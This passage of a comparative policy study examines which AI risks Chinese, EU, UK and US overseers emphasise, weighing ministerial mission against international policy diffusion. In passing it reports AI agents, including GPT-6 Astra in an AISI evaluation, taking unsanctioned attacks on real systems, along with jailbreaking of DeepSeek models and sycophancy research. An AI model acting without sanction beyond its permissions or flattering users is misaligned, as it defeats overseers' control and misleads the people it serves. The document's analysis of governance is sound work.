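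State officials have gone further on chatbots. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

The same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Several states had already investigated the company after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. According to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, the attorneys general want any sale to address the company's safety and privacy problems. The company's records include what children told the chatbot about their feelings and health, and a buyer might acquire these records along with the software.

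### The European Union: bans on specific practices

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans, in force since February 2025, are especially relevant to consumers. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation; loneliness is not listed. Both require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. An app that invented emergencies to stop a child from logging off, until she became seriously ill from lack of sleep, might meet that test, but one that was merely hard to stop using probably would not.

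From 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on sexual images can reach the developer of an app of any size, including a small one that a boy uses to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. The Digital Services Act, which the Commission used to investigate X over Grok's images, has no special duties for an app that small. The new ban falls under Article 5 of the AI Act, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

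National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement, with support from the AI Office. A consumer's protection could therefore depend on how well their country staffs its authority.

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly over its age checks. The case also shows the limits of relying on privacy law. The regulator could act on how the company handled personal data and checked ages, but users' dependence on the app is not in itself a breach of data protection law.

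### The United Kingdom: Ofcom and the data protection regulator

The Grok images also led to two British investigations. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people from illegal content. In February the ICO, the data protection regulator, began investigating how X and its sister company xAI had used personal data in connection with Grok.

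Ofcom and the ICO can both investigate companies over the same fake image. Ofcom can examine whether X assessed the risk of such images and removed them quickly, while the ICO can examine whether the companies had a lawful reason to process the victim's photograph. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the ICO up to 4%.

The Online Safety Act does not cover all chatbots, however. It mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users can see one another's content. A chatbot that talks privately to one person may be none of these. Ofcom said in February that this prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. Ministers promised that month to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help victims of fake nudes, but not people who become dependent on a chatbot whose messages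 are all legal.

### Division of labour or indifference

An institute that ignores consumer harm may be leaving it to an agency better equipped to deal with it. The best support for this argument comes from Britain, where AISI can't fine anyone but Ofcom and the ICO can. When ministers excluded bias from AISI's work in 2025, their department was responsible for AISI and sponsored both regulators, so they had good reason to avoid duplication. The EU code's drafters likewise pointed to other laws when they made assessing discrimination optional.

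The American evidence for a division of labour is weaker. The FTC opened its inquiry into AI companions three months after the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, which would fit such a division. But Ferguson presented the inquiry as part of the FTC's own priority of protecting children online, not as work that another agency had left to it, so the two agencies may cover different harms without anyone having planned it.

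China fits the argument least well because the CAC deals with both political content and emotional dependence. TC260's framework also lists dependence, so there is no omission to explain.

Even a planned division of labour would work poorly if the consumer agencies didn't know how the models behave. AISI has specialists who can measure how readily a chatbot flatters its users. The FTC has asked companies for documents, but these may contain little about harms the companies never measured. Sharing AISI-style research with regulators would help, but particular products would still need testing.

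Most of these agencies also act late. By the time the 40 attorneys general filed their notice, a boy had died and Character Technologies was bankrupt. China's measures are better in this respect, because a company must assess a companion service before launch, including how it recognises and handles users in crisis, and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. But the company does the assessment itself, and Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't apply to services offered from abroad.

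Adults who become attached to ordinary assistants are not clearly protected in any of the four jurisdictions. China's measures exclude work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction, so an assistant that a user confides in every night is a borderline case. In the US, the FTC's inquiry into AI companions focuses on children and teenagers. In the EU, the user would have to show manipulation or exploitation as well as significant harm, and in the UK, the user's private conversations might be outside the Online Safety Act.

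The division of labour is even harder to defend when it comes to discrimination. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules meant to address it. In the US, the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that could discourage companies from following state laws on the subject. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, targeted discrimination by automated systems.

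PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the FTC's proposed statement as a response to alleged political bias. So the FTC is taking up content control while warning companies about one way of complying with state rules on a consumer harm that CAISI doesn't cover. The statement was still only a proposal in July, and federal civil rights law still applies to an employer that uses a biased model. But a rejected job applicant would have to discover and prove the bias, because CAISI has published no test for it.

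## Does attention follow the parent body? The documents side by side

According to the mission hypothesis, the overseers favour the risks that their parent bodies already dealt with, even though their subject is advanced AI as a whole. This would be more surprising than an established regulator keeping to its own field, as Britain's data protection regulator does when it investigates how companies use personal data, or the FTC when it investigates deceptive claims.

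### What the hypothesis predicts

No one who has read the overseers' documents can make a blind prediction, so the predictions below rest only on what each parent or lead body did before it took on advanced AI.

| Parent or lead body | Established work | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Policing online content | TC260 stresses content control | Stricter tests for another class of risk |
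| European Commission | Running the single market; enforcing laws on rights | The AI Office stresses fair markets and consumer harms such as discrimination | Other risks mandatory, rights optional |
| Commerce Department | Competitiveness, measurement and standards | CAISI compares American and foreign AI and writes standards | No such comparisons |
| NSA | Intelligence and the defence of networks | Cyberattacks come first | Tests for other risks before cyberattacks |
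| DSIT, until July 2026 | Science, innovation and technology policy | Almost nothing | Hard to name anything |

The prediction for the Commission is less precise than the one for the CAC. DG Connect's own brief is consistent with an emphasis on almost any risk, so the prediction is based on what the Commission as a whole has long done.

DSIT's mission fits every class of risk, so it doesn't predict which ones the AI Security Institute would prioritise. DSIT ran online safety policy, which would explain attention to content control, and sponsored the data protection regulator, which would explain attention to consumer harm. A science ministry could also take an interest in misalignment as a research problem. Misuse fits too, because the institute wrote in its agenda that security risks must be addressed "to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". That reason would equally justify work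 on a chatbot that insults customers and one that helps hackers.

### The scores

The scores are this report's own, and no second coder has checked them. Each cell takes the highest level that any of the body's public documents reached:

- Absent: the documents compared here don't mention the risk.
- Named: a document mentions the risk, or gives advice that nobody has to follow.
- Test or duty: officials test for the risk, or companies must act on it to comply with a code or get a service accepted.
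- Published results: the body has published findings about the risk.

The Chinese chatbot standard used here is the final text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It kept the 31 risks, the 5% limit on bad training data and the 90% pass mark from TC260's 2024 document. The NSA has published no framework of its own, so its row is based on President Trump's June 2026 order and the incident guidance the agency wrote with NIST and CISA.

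| Body | Content control | Misuse | Misalignment | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Test or duty: 90% of sampled output must be free of the listed risks | Named: the framework's entries on cyberattacks and weapons | Named: the framework's principle of preventing loss of control | Test or duty: consent before personal data goes into training |
| AI Office | Named: illegal, hateful and false content, as examples of further risks in the code | Test or duty: mandatory assessment of weapons and cyber offence | Test or duty: mandatory assessment of loss of control | Test or duty: reports of serious harm to health or rights |
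| AISI | Published results: a study of chatbots and voters | Published results: cyber reports on Mythos Preview and others | Published results: GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks | Published results: research on sycophancy |
| CAISI | Published results: party narratives in Chinese models' answers | Published results: hijacking and jailbreaking of DeepSeek's models | Named: guidance on agents that act without instruction | Named: a warning about consumers in the DeepSeek release |
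| NSA | Absent: nothing in section 3 of the order | Test or duty: classified cyber benchmarks | Named: the same guidance on agents | Absent: nothing in section 3 of the order |

The levels record how far a body took a subject, not how much attention the subject got. AISI gets the top score for both content control and misuse, although the first score is based on one study and the second on dozens of tests. A duty on every company that signs a code also scores lower than a published finding, though it may matter more.

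Several cells were close calls. The EU code's duty on consumer harm applies only after a serious incident. If only pre-release assessments counted, that cell would drop to "named". CAISI's score for consumer harm comes from one sentence in which NIST warned that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship may pose a risk to consumers, among others.

TC260's score for misuse could be higher. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes a TC260 guide on AI emergencies that covers AI-generated cyberattacks and sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The guide doesn't raise the score here because it is advisory, but a coder who thought officials would expect companies to follow it could reasonably disagree.

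### The predictions one by one

The CAC prediction holds for the tests that companies have to pass. Consumer harm and content control have the same score in the table, but the political tests are stricter. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the May 2024 draft standard limited both the questions a chatbot must refuse and the list of blocked keywords to political and discrimination risks.

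Regional officials may be even stricter. The draft required a model to refuse 95% of forbidden questions. Bit Wise reports that the technology company NetEase advised developers to reach at least 97%, because the CAC's provincial offices often wanted more than the minimum. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend extra caution.

The same prediction fails for TC260's 2024 framework, where only four of the fifteen risks that fit a class were about content control. So whether the hypothesis holds for China depends on which document better reflects TC260's priorities. The tests are the better guide, because a company that ignores them may not be able to launch its chatbot.

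The prediction fails for the Commission, because the code makes four other risks mandatory and leaves discrimination and privacy to each company's judgement. The Commission's own later steps, such as adding fundamental rights to its list of risks, fit a body concerned with markets and rights better than the code does, which outside experts wrote.

The prediction for Commerce holds, but mostly outside the four classes. Half the main findings in the DeepSeek evaluation concerned performance, cost and adoption. When CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies in May 2026, it said the agreements would help the government understand the state of international AI competition. In July, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), which is ordinary work for a measurement agency.

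Commerce's mission explains much less about why CAISI chose the dangers it did. The agreements of May 2026, whose stated purpose was national security, gave the government early access to models from five companies, by the count in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. An interagency group of national security experts also gives CAISI feedback on its evaluations. If CAISI had belonged to a defence ministry, the same focus would have looked like good evidence that attention follows the parent body.

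The prediction about the NSA holds in the text of the order, because section 3 tells the agencies to measure only cyber capability. But the president presumably gave the NSA this job because it knows about cyberattacks, so the match was almost guaranteed.

Nobody outside government can check how the NSA uses its new role. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describe the August framework as a way to evaluate cyber risks, whereas Axios' sources spoke of broader "national security risks". The White House order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so some results may never become public. Semafor defends some secrecy, arguing that offensive and defensive cyber knowledge is worth keeping private. That is a fair argument about policy,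 but the prediction remains untested in practice.

The prediction for DSIT can't be tested, for the reasons already given, so AISI's emphasis on cyberattacks and misalignment doesn't count for or against the hypothesis.

### Chinese and American concern with content

TC260 and CAISI both work on content control, but the risk for TC260 is that a chatbot produces politically unapproved output, while for CAISI it is that a chatbot agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

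Suppose that a user asks a chatbot about the status of Taiwan.

| The chatbot's answer | Chinese test | CAISI's narrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the party's position | Acceptable | Goes up |
| Argues that Taiwan is a separate country | Fails, because separatism is a listed risk | Stays at zero |
| Refuses to discuss the subject | Passes if the question is one that the model should refuse | Appears to stay at zero |

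Only a refusal can do well on both tests, though it gives the user no information. A company that wanted to sell one model in both countries would have some reason to make it avoid the subject, as far as China's limit on refusing questions it should answer allows.

Both governments also present their concern as one about accuracy. The Standardization Administration of China tells providers to bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", while NIST calls the party narratives "inaccurate and misleading". Failing a Chinese test can keep a chatbot off the market, whereas a high score from CAISI only gives buyers a reason to choose another model.

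The shared content control label lowers the measured distance between the two documents. Of the 26 risks in TC260's chatbot tests that fit a class, 8 are content control and 18 are consumer harm. Of the three risk findings in the DeepSeek evaluation, two are misuse and one is content control. The distance between the documents is about 0.69. It would be 1 if content control were split into output that a government disapproves of and output that repeats a foreign government's line, because the documents would then share no class.

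The hypothesis that attention follows the parent body explains the Chinese case but not the American one. An internet regulator that already removes political posts would naturally extend the practice to chatbots, but nothing in the Commerce Department's work would lead one to expect a test for propaganda.

### Changes within one body

Comparisons between countries are weak evidence because too many things differ at once. TC260 and CAISI have different parent bodies, but they also work under different political systems, write for different companies and publish different kinds of document, any of which could explain a difference in emphasis. When one body changes its emphasis, most of these conditions stay the same, so there are fewer explanations to rule out.

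All four overseers changed their emphasis while their parent bodies stayed the same, so a change of parent can't explain the shifts. The EU code came to treat discrimination as an optional risk to consider, and British ministers excluded bias from AISI's work. CAISI took up the issue of Chinese Communist Party narratives, then left it out of its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. TC260 gave more attention to loss of control in its later frameworks. AISI similarly said its agenda had evolved with AI capabilities and risks and with "government and international priorities".

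TC260 dropped misalignment from its chatbot tests but expanded its coverage in its risk frameworks, so a comparison based on either series alone would give the wrong idea of how its concern was changing. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of February 2024 had a passage on misalignment and weapons. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard of May 2024 omitted the entire passage. Four months later, TC260 listed similar dangers in its first framework, and it later described them in more detail.

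There are only two changes of parent or lead body to examine, and neither settles whether attention follows the parent body. AISI has published no new agenda since it moved to the Cabinet Office. In the US, according to the Hindustan Times, a national security memo from the week of the June order mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. But the president changed the emphasis and the lead agency at the same time, so the US case can't show that one caused the other.

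Changes within one body help to explain why an emphasis shifted, but not why it was there originally. Every version of the Chinese chatbot rules has included strict tests for political content, which could be because the parent body has stayed the same.

### Only binding documents, or only those from 2026

None of the documents in the table binds a developer by itself. The Chinese standard is a recommended one, the EU code is voluntary, and the American order rules out a mandatory licence. The table would show "absent" in every cell if it counted only binding texts.

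The laws behind the documents are more useful to compare, though only for China and the EU. Zhang and colleagues summarise the CAC's interim measures on generative AI, which require providers to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly and respect individual rights. They judge that China's measures mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophes. Chinese law would therefore impose duties on content control and consumer harm, but it would impose a clear duty on misalignment only if the CAC's May 2026 policy on agents counts as law.

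In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but leaves the four specified risks to the code of practice. Its bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and, from 2 December 2026, sexual images made without consent would make preventing consumer harm the clearest duty.

Both results fit the predictions better than the original table does. But this version mostly tests whether the CAC follows its mission when it writes rules, which is hardly in doubt. The EU's legislators passed the AI Act, so the Act isn't the Commission's choice alone.

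Restricting the table to documents published in 2026 changes different cells.

| Body | Content control | Misuse | Misalignment | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| AI Office | Absent | Test or duty | Test or duty | Test or duty |
| AISI | Absent | Published results | Published results | Published results |
| CAISI | Absent | Published results | Named | Absent |
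| NSA | Absent | Test or duty | Named | Absent |

TC260's scores fall because the chatbot standard, though still in force, dates from 2025. Its new framework lists all four classes but sets no tests for any of them, so content control no longer stands out among TC260's own concerns. But TC260 is now the only one of the five bodies to name content control. The CAC prediction therefore fits less well when TC260's concerns are compared with each other, and better when TC260 is compared with bodies in other countries. Adding the CAC's own 2026 measures on human-like AI would restore the duties on content control and consumer harm.

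The AI Office's scores for 2026 rely on the Commission's August list of five risks, which included fundamental rights. Using this list makes the Commission's prediction look better than it did on the code alone, even though the list gave signatories no new duties. Only the scores for content control and consumer harm differ between the two tables, while those for misuse and misalignment are the same.

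### Too few cases

Only three of the five predictions point to one of the four classes: content control for the CAC, consumer harm for the Commission and misuse for the NSA. On a generous reading, two of the three came true. If missions had no effect and each body's main concern were picked at random from the four classes, at least two would still come true about 16% of the time. Without the NSA, whose task the president chose, one of the two remaining predictions came true, and at least one would do so by chance about 44% of the time.

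Even these figures are based on the assumption that the bodies are independent, which they aren't. CAISI and the NSA answer to the same president, and the same piece of guidance determines a cell in each of their rows. AISI and CAISI have tested models together.

A larger sample is possible. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Its scores can't show whether attention follows the parent body, because they measure how prepared each country is to govern AI, such as whether it has a system for reporting incidents, and not which risks its officials stress. But researchers could record which ministry each overseer in those 24 countries answers to and which risks that ministry's mission suggests the overseer will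 stress, and then code the countries' risk documents.

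## Why the risk lists resemble each other: borrowing or ministerial mission

Documents from a Chinese committee under an internet regulator, a department of the European Commission and a British research institute all cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. American documents also cover all three, though not in a single text. If each overseer followed only its parent body's mission, the lists should differ more than they do. Governments may have borrowed from one another or noticed the same dangers separately.

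### How policies spread between governments

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently. Similar policies, such as two matching risk lists, are compatible with either explanation, so Simmons and her colleagues look for evidence of four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

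*Learning* occurs when evidence from another country changes what officials believe. A finance ministry can study growth figures after a privatisation abroad, but listing an AI risk produces no such figures. Overseers can therefore learn from each other's test results but hardly from each other's lists. Simmons and colleagues also warn that officials tend to look at a few prominent cases rather than all the evidence, and that those who follow a few leaders can ignore what they know themselves.

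Whether overseers borrow from each other matters to anyone who treats their agreement as evidence that a danger is real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that self-copying models are a serious danger, and that a competent overseer is four times as likely to list the danger if it is serious as if it isn't. One listing should raise her estimate to 50%. A second should raise it to 80% if that overseer judged the danger independently, but leave it at 50% if it copied the first.

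In *competition*, governments match their rivals' rules to keep investment and exports. Rules spread this way fastest between economic equals, and mainly when they cost companies money. Adding loss of control to a voluntary framework costs companies almost nothing, so competition is a poor explanation for why the lists are similar. It better explains why governments hesitate to make the lists binding, as when President Trump postponed his order on model testing because of the American lead over China.

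*Coercion* is pressure from a stronger country, through force, money or control of expertise. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review, treats it as the exception among the mechanisms because the weaker government does not really choose. To prove coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted this particular policy and trace how the pressure worked. Loss of control is an unlikely case of coercion because the United States has the most leverage over other countries' AI policy, but its overseer gave the risk little attention until 2026. A softer version is more plausible, in which the American companies with the most expertise supplied the vocabulary that governments then used.

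*Emulation* means adopting what respected peers or experts consider proper, without being able to check that it works. Expert communities can identify a new problem as well as propose a solution. Governments may also adopt a norm for symbolic reasons. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. An AI risk that spreads by emulation could likewise be listed in many frameworks but covered by few tests.

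### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists have a similar theory about organisations. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article), DiMaggio and Powell describe how organisations in one field become more alike as people try to improve them. They attribute this *isomorphism* to coercive, mimetic and normative processes, which correspond roughly to pressure, imitation and shared professional standards.

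Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York television station that lost government money under President Reagan and came under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington. Organisations also grow alike as their work becomes a profession and staff move between employers.

DiMaggio and Powell hypothesised that organisations are more likely to imitate one another when their technology is uncertain and their goals are ambiguous. Both conditions apply to AI overseers, so imitation should be common among them. Their structures look alike. Britain and the United States each set up an "AI Safety Institute" in 2023, and each removed "safety" from the name in 2025. Geopolitechs compared China's main vehicle for AI safety governance with the British, French and American institutes. But institutes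 with the same name and structure may still prioritise different risks.

*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) argues that the same pressures can also keep organisations different. Existing institutions give power to people who then defend them. A government may therefore add a new layer of policy and leave the old one in place, as some countries added private pensions to public ones. China's treatment of AI risk fits this pattern. TC260 added weapons and loss of control to its frameworks, while the tests for political content stayed strict. The pension example also suggests watching whether the new layer grows faster than the old one, because that can gradually change the whole system.

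### Agency mission and political direction

Theories of bureaucracy explain an agency's behaviour by factors inside the agency more than by the influence of foreign peers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, drew from Wilson's work a warning that a narrow vision can undermine an agency's mission. On this reasoning, an overseer inside an old agency would describe AI risks in its colleagues' terms and be slow to notice unfamiliar ones.

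Wilson's theory supports the mission hypothesis less than this suggests. The free-market think tank FEE, reviewing his book, highlights his claim that constraints drive government agencies more than goals do. AISI and CAISI both rely on developers' cooperation, so they might test whatever companies will allow, regardless of their parent departments' missions.

Graham Allison and Morton Halperin developed a related theory in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). They focused on foreign policy and national security but thought the theory could easily be extended to other subjects. It is usually summarised as the claim that officials' positions on policy depend on the posts they hold. According to Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the interests that matter in this approach are an agency's budget, autonomy, morale and scope. An overseer therefore has a reason to borrow from foreign risk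 lists, since a risk that worries other governments can help it win money and staff at home.

Agencies also rely on routines. Krasner explains that an organisation facing a new problem has usually prepared for something similar, so it offers the options it already has. China's chatbot tests fit this pattern well, since they use keyword lists borrowed from the policing of websites.

Krasner thought the theory underestimated political leaders. A president chooses the heads of agencies, assigns tasks and decides whose advice to hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military urged the use of force, while the secretary of defence favoured a much more peaceful response. Routines also can't explain sudden changes of policy, such as President Nixon's visit to China. In Krasner's view, agencies decide policy for themselves only when the president pays little attention.

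This would limit the mission hypothesis to subjects that leaders neglect. The hypothesis fits the American tests, whose subjects the White House largely chose, better than it fits AISI's neglect of bias, which began before ministers excluded the subject.

None of these writers had AI risk lists in mind, but their theories imply different patterns in the documents.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording and citations | Risks that should converge |
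|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After results appear abroad | Cites foreign evidence | Those with measurable results |
| Competition | Soon after a rival changes its rules | Mentions rivals, investment or growth | Those whose rules are costly |
| Coercion | After pressure from a stronger country | Follows that country's terms | Those it cares about |
| Emulation and professional norms | After a summit or expert report | Shares vocabulary and authorities | Those that experts stress, even without local evidence |
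| Agency mission | No common date | Uses the parent's terms and older rules | None in particular |
| New capabilities | After models demonstrate a danger | Cites incidents and tests | Those that models have demonstrated |
| Political direction | After an election or an order | Repeats leaders' instructions | Only those that leaders share |

### Loss of control in official texts

Loss of control is a good risk to trace because several governments wrote about it within two years. The last column below shows whether the drafters are known to have been in contact or the texts are only similar.

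| Date | Text | Treatment of control | Link to earlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Covers models that can act autonomously | Earliest text in this table |
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Calls for AI to stay under human control | Resemblance only |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Warns of unintended problems of control | China, the EU, the UK and the US all signed |
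| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tracks model autonomy | OpenAI had attended the Bletchley summit |
| February 2024 | TC260's chatbot requirements | Ask providers to watch for deception and self-copying | China had signed at Bletchley |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies promise thresholds for severe risks | Follow-up to Bletchley |
| September 2024 | TC260's first framework | Warns that AI could seize control | Cites the Chinese initiative |
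| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Lists loss of control as a kind of malfunction | Grew out of the Bletchley summit |
| July 2025 | EU code | Makes assessment mandatory | Shares a leading author with the report |
| September 2025 | TC260's second framework | Adds a principle on preventing loss of control | Builds on the first framework |

The EU code has the best-documented link. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the code's working groups, and the code's second draft used recognition in major international reports as a criterion for choosing risks. This is good evidence that the code borrowed from an expert community, but weaker evidence that the experts caused the Commission's interest, because the AI Office chose the chairs. Simmons and colleagues raise the same problem about Latin American governments that sent economists to study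 in Chicago. The economists may have brought free-market ideas home, or the governments may have sent them because those governments already wanted such ideas.

Company policies are another possible source. In December 2023 OpenAI tracked four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The four mandatory risks in the EU's code match these almost one for one, and developers commented on drafts of the code. But the drafters didn't simply copy OpenAI's latest list, because the company stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and the code published that July still included manipulation.

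China's documents are harder to interpret. The official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, presents TC260's first framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published two weeks before the Bletchley summit. But Chinese officials have a diplomatic reason to cite their own government's initiative. And the initiative called for human control only in general terms, whereas TC260 wrote about models that copy themselves and acquire resources, which is closer to the language of foreign researchers. TC260 also warned of self-aware AI, which the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention.

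TC260's drafters could have picked up that language through several channels. China signed the declaration and was one of about 30 countries that nominated experts to advise the writers of the International AI Safety Report. The Chinese company now called Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Sheehan and Singer report that influential research laboratories, universities and companies contributed to the second framework. Borrowing is therefore plausible in China's case, but proving it would take a draft with foreign citations or an account from one of the drafters.

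The term "loss of control" is widely used but has no agreed definition. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in a Californian law, a US Senate bill, the EU code and some companies' safety policies. Some definitions include failures that already occur in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI. The report draws on 130 works to propose three degrees of severity, from "deviation", which causes limited harm, to "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction. The unsanctioned actions during AISI's July evaluation caused no known harm, so they would be at most a deviation.

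If governments had learned about the danger from each other's evidence, their definitions should have become more alike. Instead, they use the same phrase with several meanings, which fits emulation better, although Apollo Research did not study who borrowed from whom. The common wording also makes the overseers look more united than they are.

### Discrimination and political content

Discrimination appeared in the same international texts as loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned fairness and bias, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed bias beside loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Yet the UK gave discrimination less priority in February 2025, as did the EU code in March and American instructions to NIST in July. China kept nine discrimination risks in its chatbot tests. Appearing in international texts was evidently not enough to keep a risk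 on national lists.

Three retreats in five months could themselves be the result of diffusion. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that AI should be free of ideological bias and warned against excessive regulation. Britain renamed its institute three days later. The timing suggests influence, but a change of name and remit usually takes longer than three days to prepare. The three also gave different reasons. British ministers said bias was not the institute's job, the EU drafters pointed to other laws, and the White House objected to diversity policy. If one government had persuaded the others, their reasons would probably have overlapped.

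A simpler explanation for the British and European retreats is that discrimination already had laws and regulators, while loss of control had neither. New overseers could take on loss of control without taking work from anyone else. This explanation fits the mission hypothesis less well than the theory that agencies seek autonomy and scope.

China's rules on political content affected American policy, though they did not spread to the EU or the UK. CAISI tests Chinese models for party narratives partly because Chinese companies have to satisfy those rules. This is interdependence as Simmons and colleagues define it, since one government's choice shaped another's. The resulting test penalises some of the answers that the Chinese tests favour, which fits Beckert's argument that the forces behind imitation can also produce divergence. Looking only for copied wording would miss this connection.

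### New capabilities as a common cause

Governments can also reach the same conclusion because they face the same events. Simmons and colleagues compare this to a change in world prices, which every government notices but each must decide how to handle. The explanation is strong for cyberattacks, because the results of spring 2026 gave Britain and the United States the same reason to worry and both acted within months.

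This explanation works less well for why loss of control first appeared on the lists. Governments were writing about it in 2023, when the best public models could do only a few minutes of skilled human work at a time. The agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems came three years later. Weapons were also listed early, with NIST including them in 2024 although the research it cited had found little added danger. Both risks were probably listed because of experts' forecasts rather than anything models had done.

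New capabilities better explain why overseers gave loss of control more weight in 2026. TC260 added a long appendix on agents, AISI published on unsanctioned attacks, and NIST wrote guidance on agents that act without instruction. These bodies answer to different parent organisations and political leaders, so neither mission nor political direction can easily explain why they acted so close together. The three responses were not fully independent, though, because companies and institutes publish their findings internationally and overseers can react to the same reported incidents.

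### How researchers could test for diffusion

The articles that Simmons and colleagues introduce give examples of stronger evidence. One examined treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign when their main competitors for trade and investment had signed, which supports competition as an explanation. Countries that used International Monetary Fund loans were also more likely to sign, so some may have been coerced. The study found no sign that countries copied others with the same language, region or colonial history.

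Another article, on cuts to public employment in wealthy countries, found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. An expert community had already defined cuts as the solution. AI overseers could learn in a similarly biased way, acting on every alarming test and ignoring reassuring ones.

Comparisons of AI policy often measure agreement without tracing its cause. The overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found between Chinese and American documents, for example, doesn't show whether either country influenced the other. A study of diffusion would need dated documents from many overseers, including some that had not yet listed the risk. It could then estimate the chance that overseer $i$ adds a risk in period $t$:

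$$p_{it} = \sigma(\alpha + \beta N_{it} + \gamma C_t + \delta M_i + \lambda L_{it})$$

Here $N_{it}$ is the share of the overseer's close partners that had already listed the risk, and $C_t$ measures what models could do by then. $M_i$ records whether the risk belongs to the parent body's established work, and $L_{it}$ records instructions from political leaders. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as in CAISI's comparison of models, and $\alpha$ sets the starting level. A clearly positive $\beta$ would support borrowing, while a positive $\delta$ would support the mission hypothesis.

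The main obstacle to explaining the resemblance with a statistical model is that few overseers exist and many of them attend the same meetings. If ten institutes add loss of control to their lists in the year after a summit and a major incident, the model can't separate the effects of the two events. Researchers would probably learn more from interviewing drafters and reading the comments they received on early versions than from adding variables to the model.

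### A borrowed list with local enforcement

Overseers may borrow their lists of risks but follow their parent body's mission in deciding which risks to emphasise and which rules to enforce. China offers the best evidence for this. Its frameworks share several risks with foreign documents, but the tests that can delay a product mostly cover what the CAC already policed.

Ministerial mission explains the EU's enforcement better than its text. The code gives loss of control the same mandatory status as cyberattacks, which would be unexpected given the Commission's history. But the AI Office's widest round of formal requests was about copyright and missing information, which is ordinary work for a market regulator. This focus could change, since checking for missing documents is much quicker than evaluating a model, and the office has been enforcing these duties only since August 2026.

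Ministerial mission explains Britain and the United States poorly, since their institutes have no enforcement powers and changed emphasis while staying under the same parent departments. Mission therefore seems to influence how an agency tests and enforces more than how much weight it gives each risk. New AI capabilities and new political leaders better explain why those weights change.

The claim about borrowing would be doubtful if early drafts showed that several overseers had chosen the same risks before their staff met or read the same expert reports. A detailed TC260 draft on self-copying models from before September 2023 would be especially strong evidence against borrowing, since it would predate every text in the table. A matching list from a country that had stayed outside the summits and the expert panels would be too.

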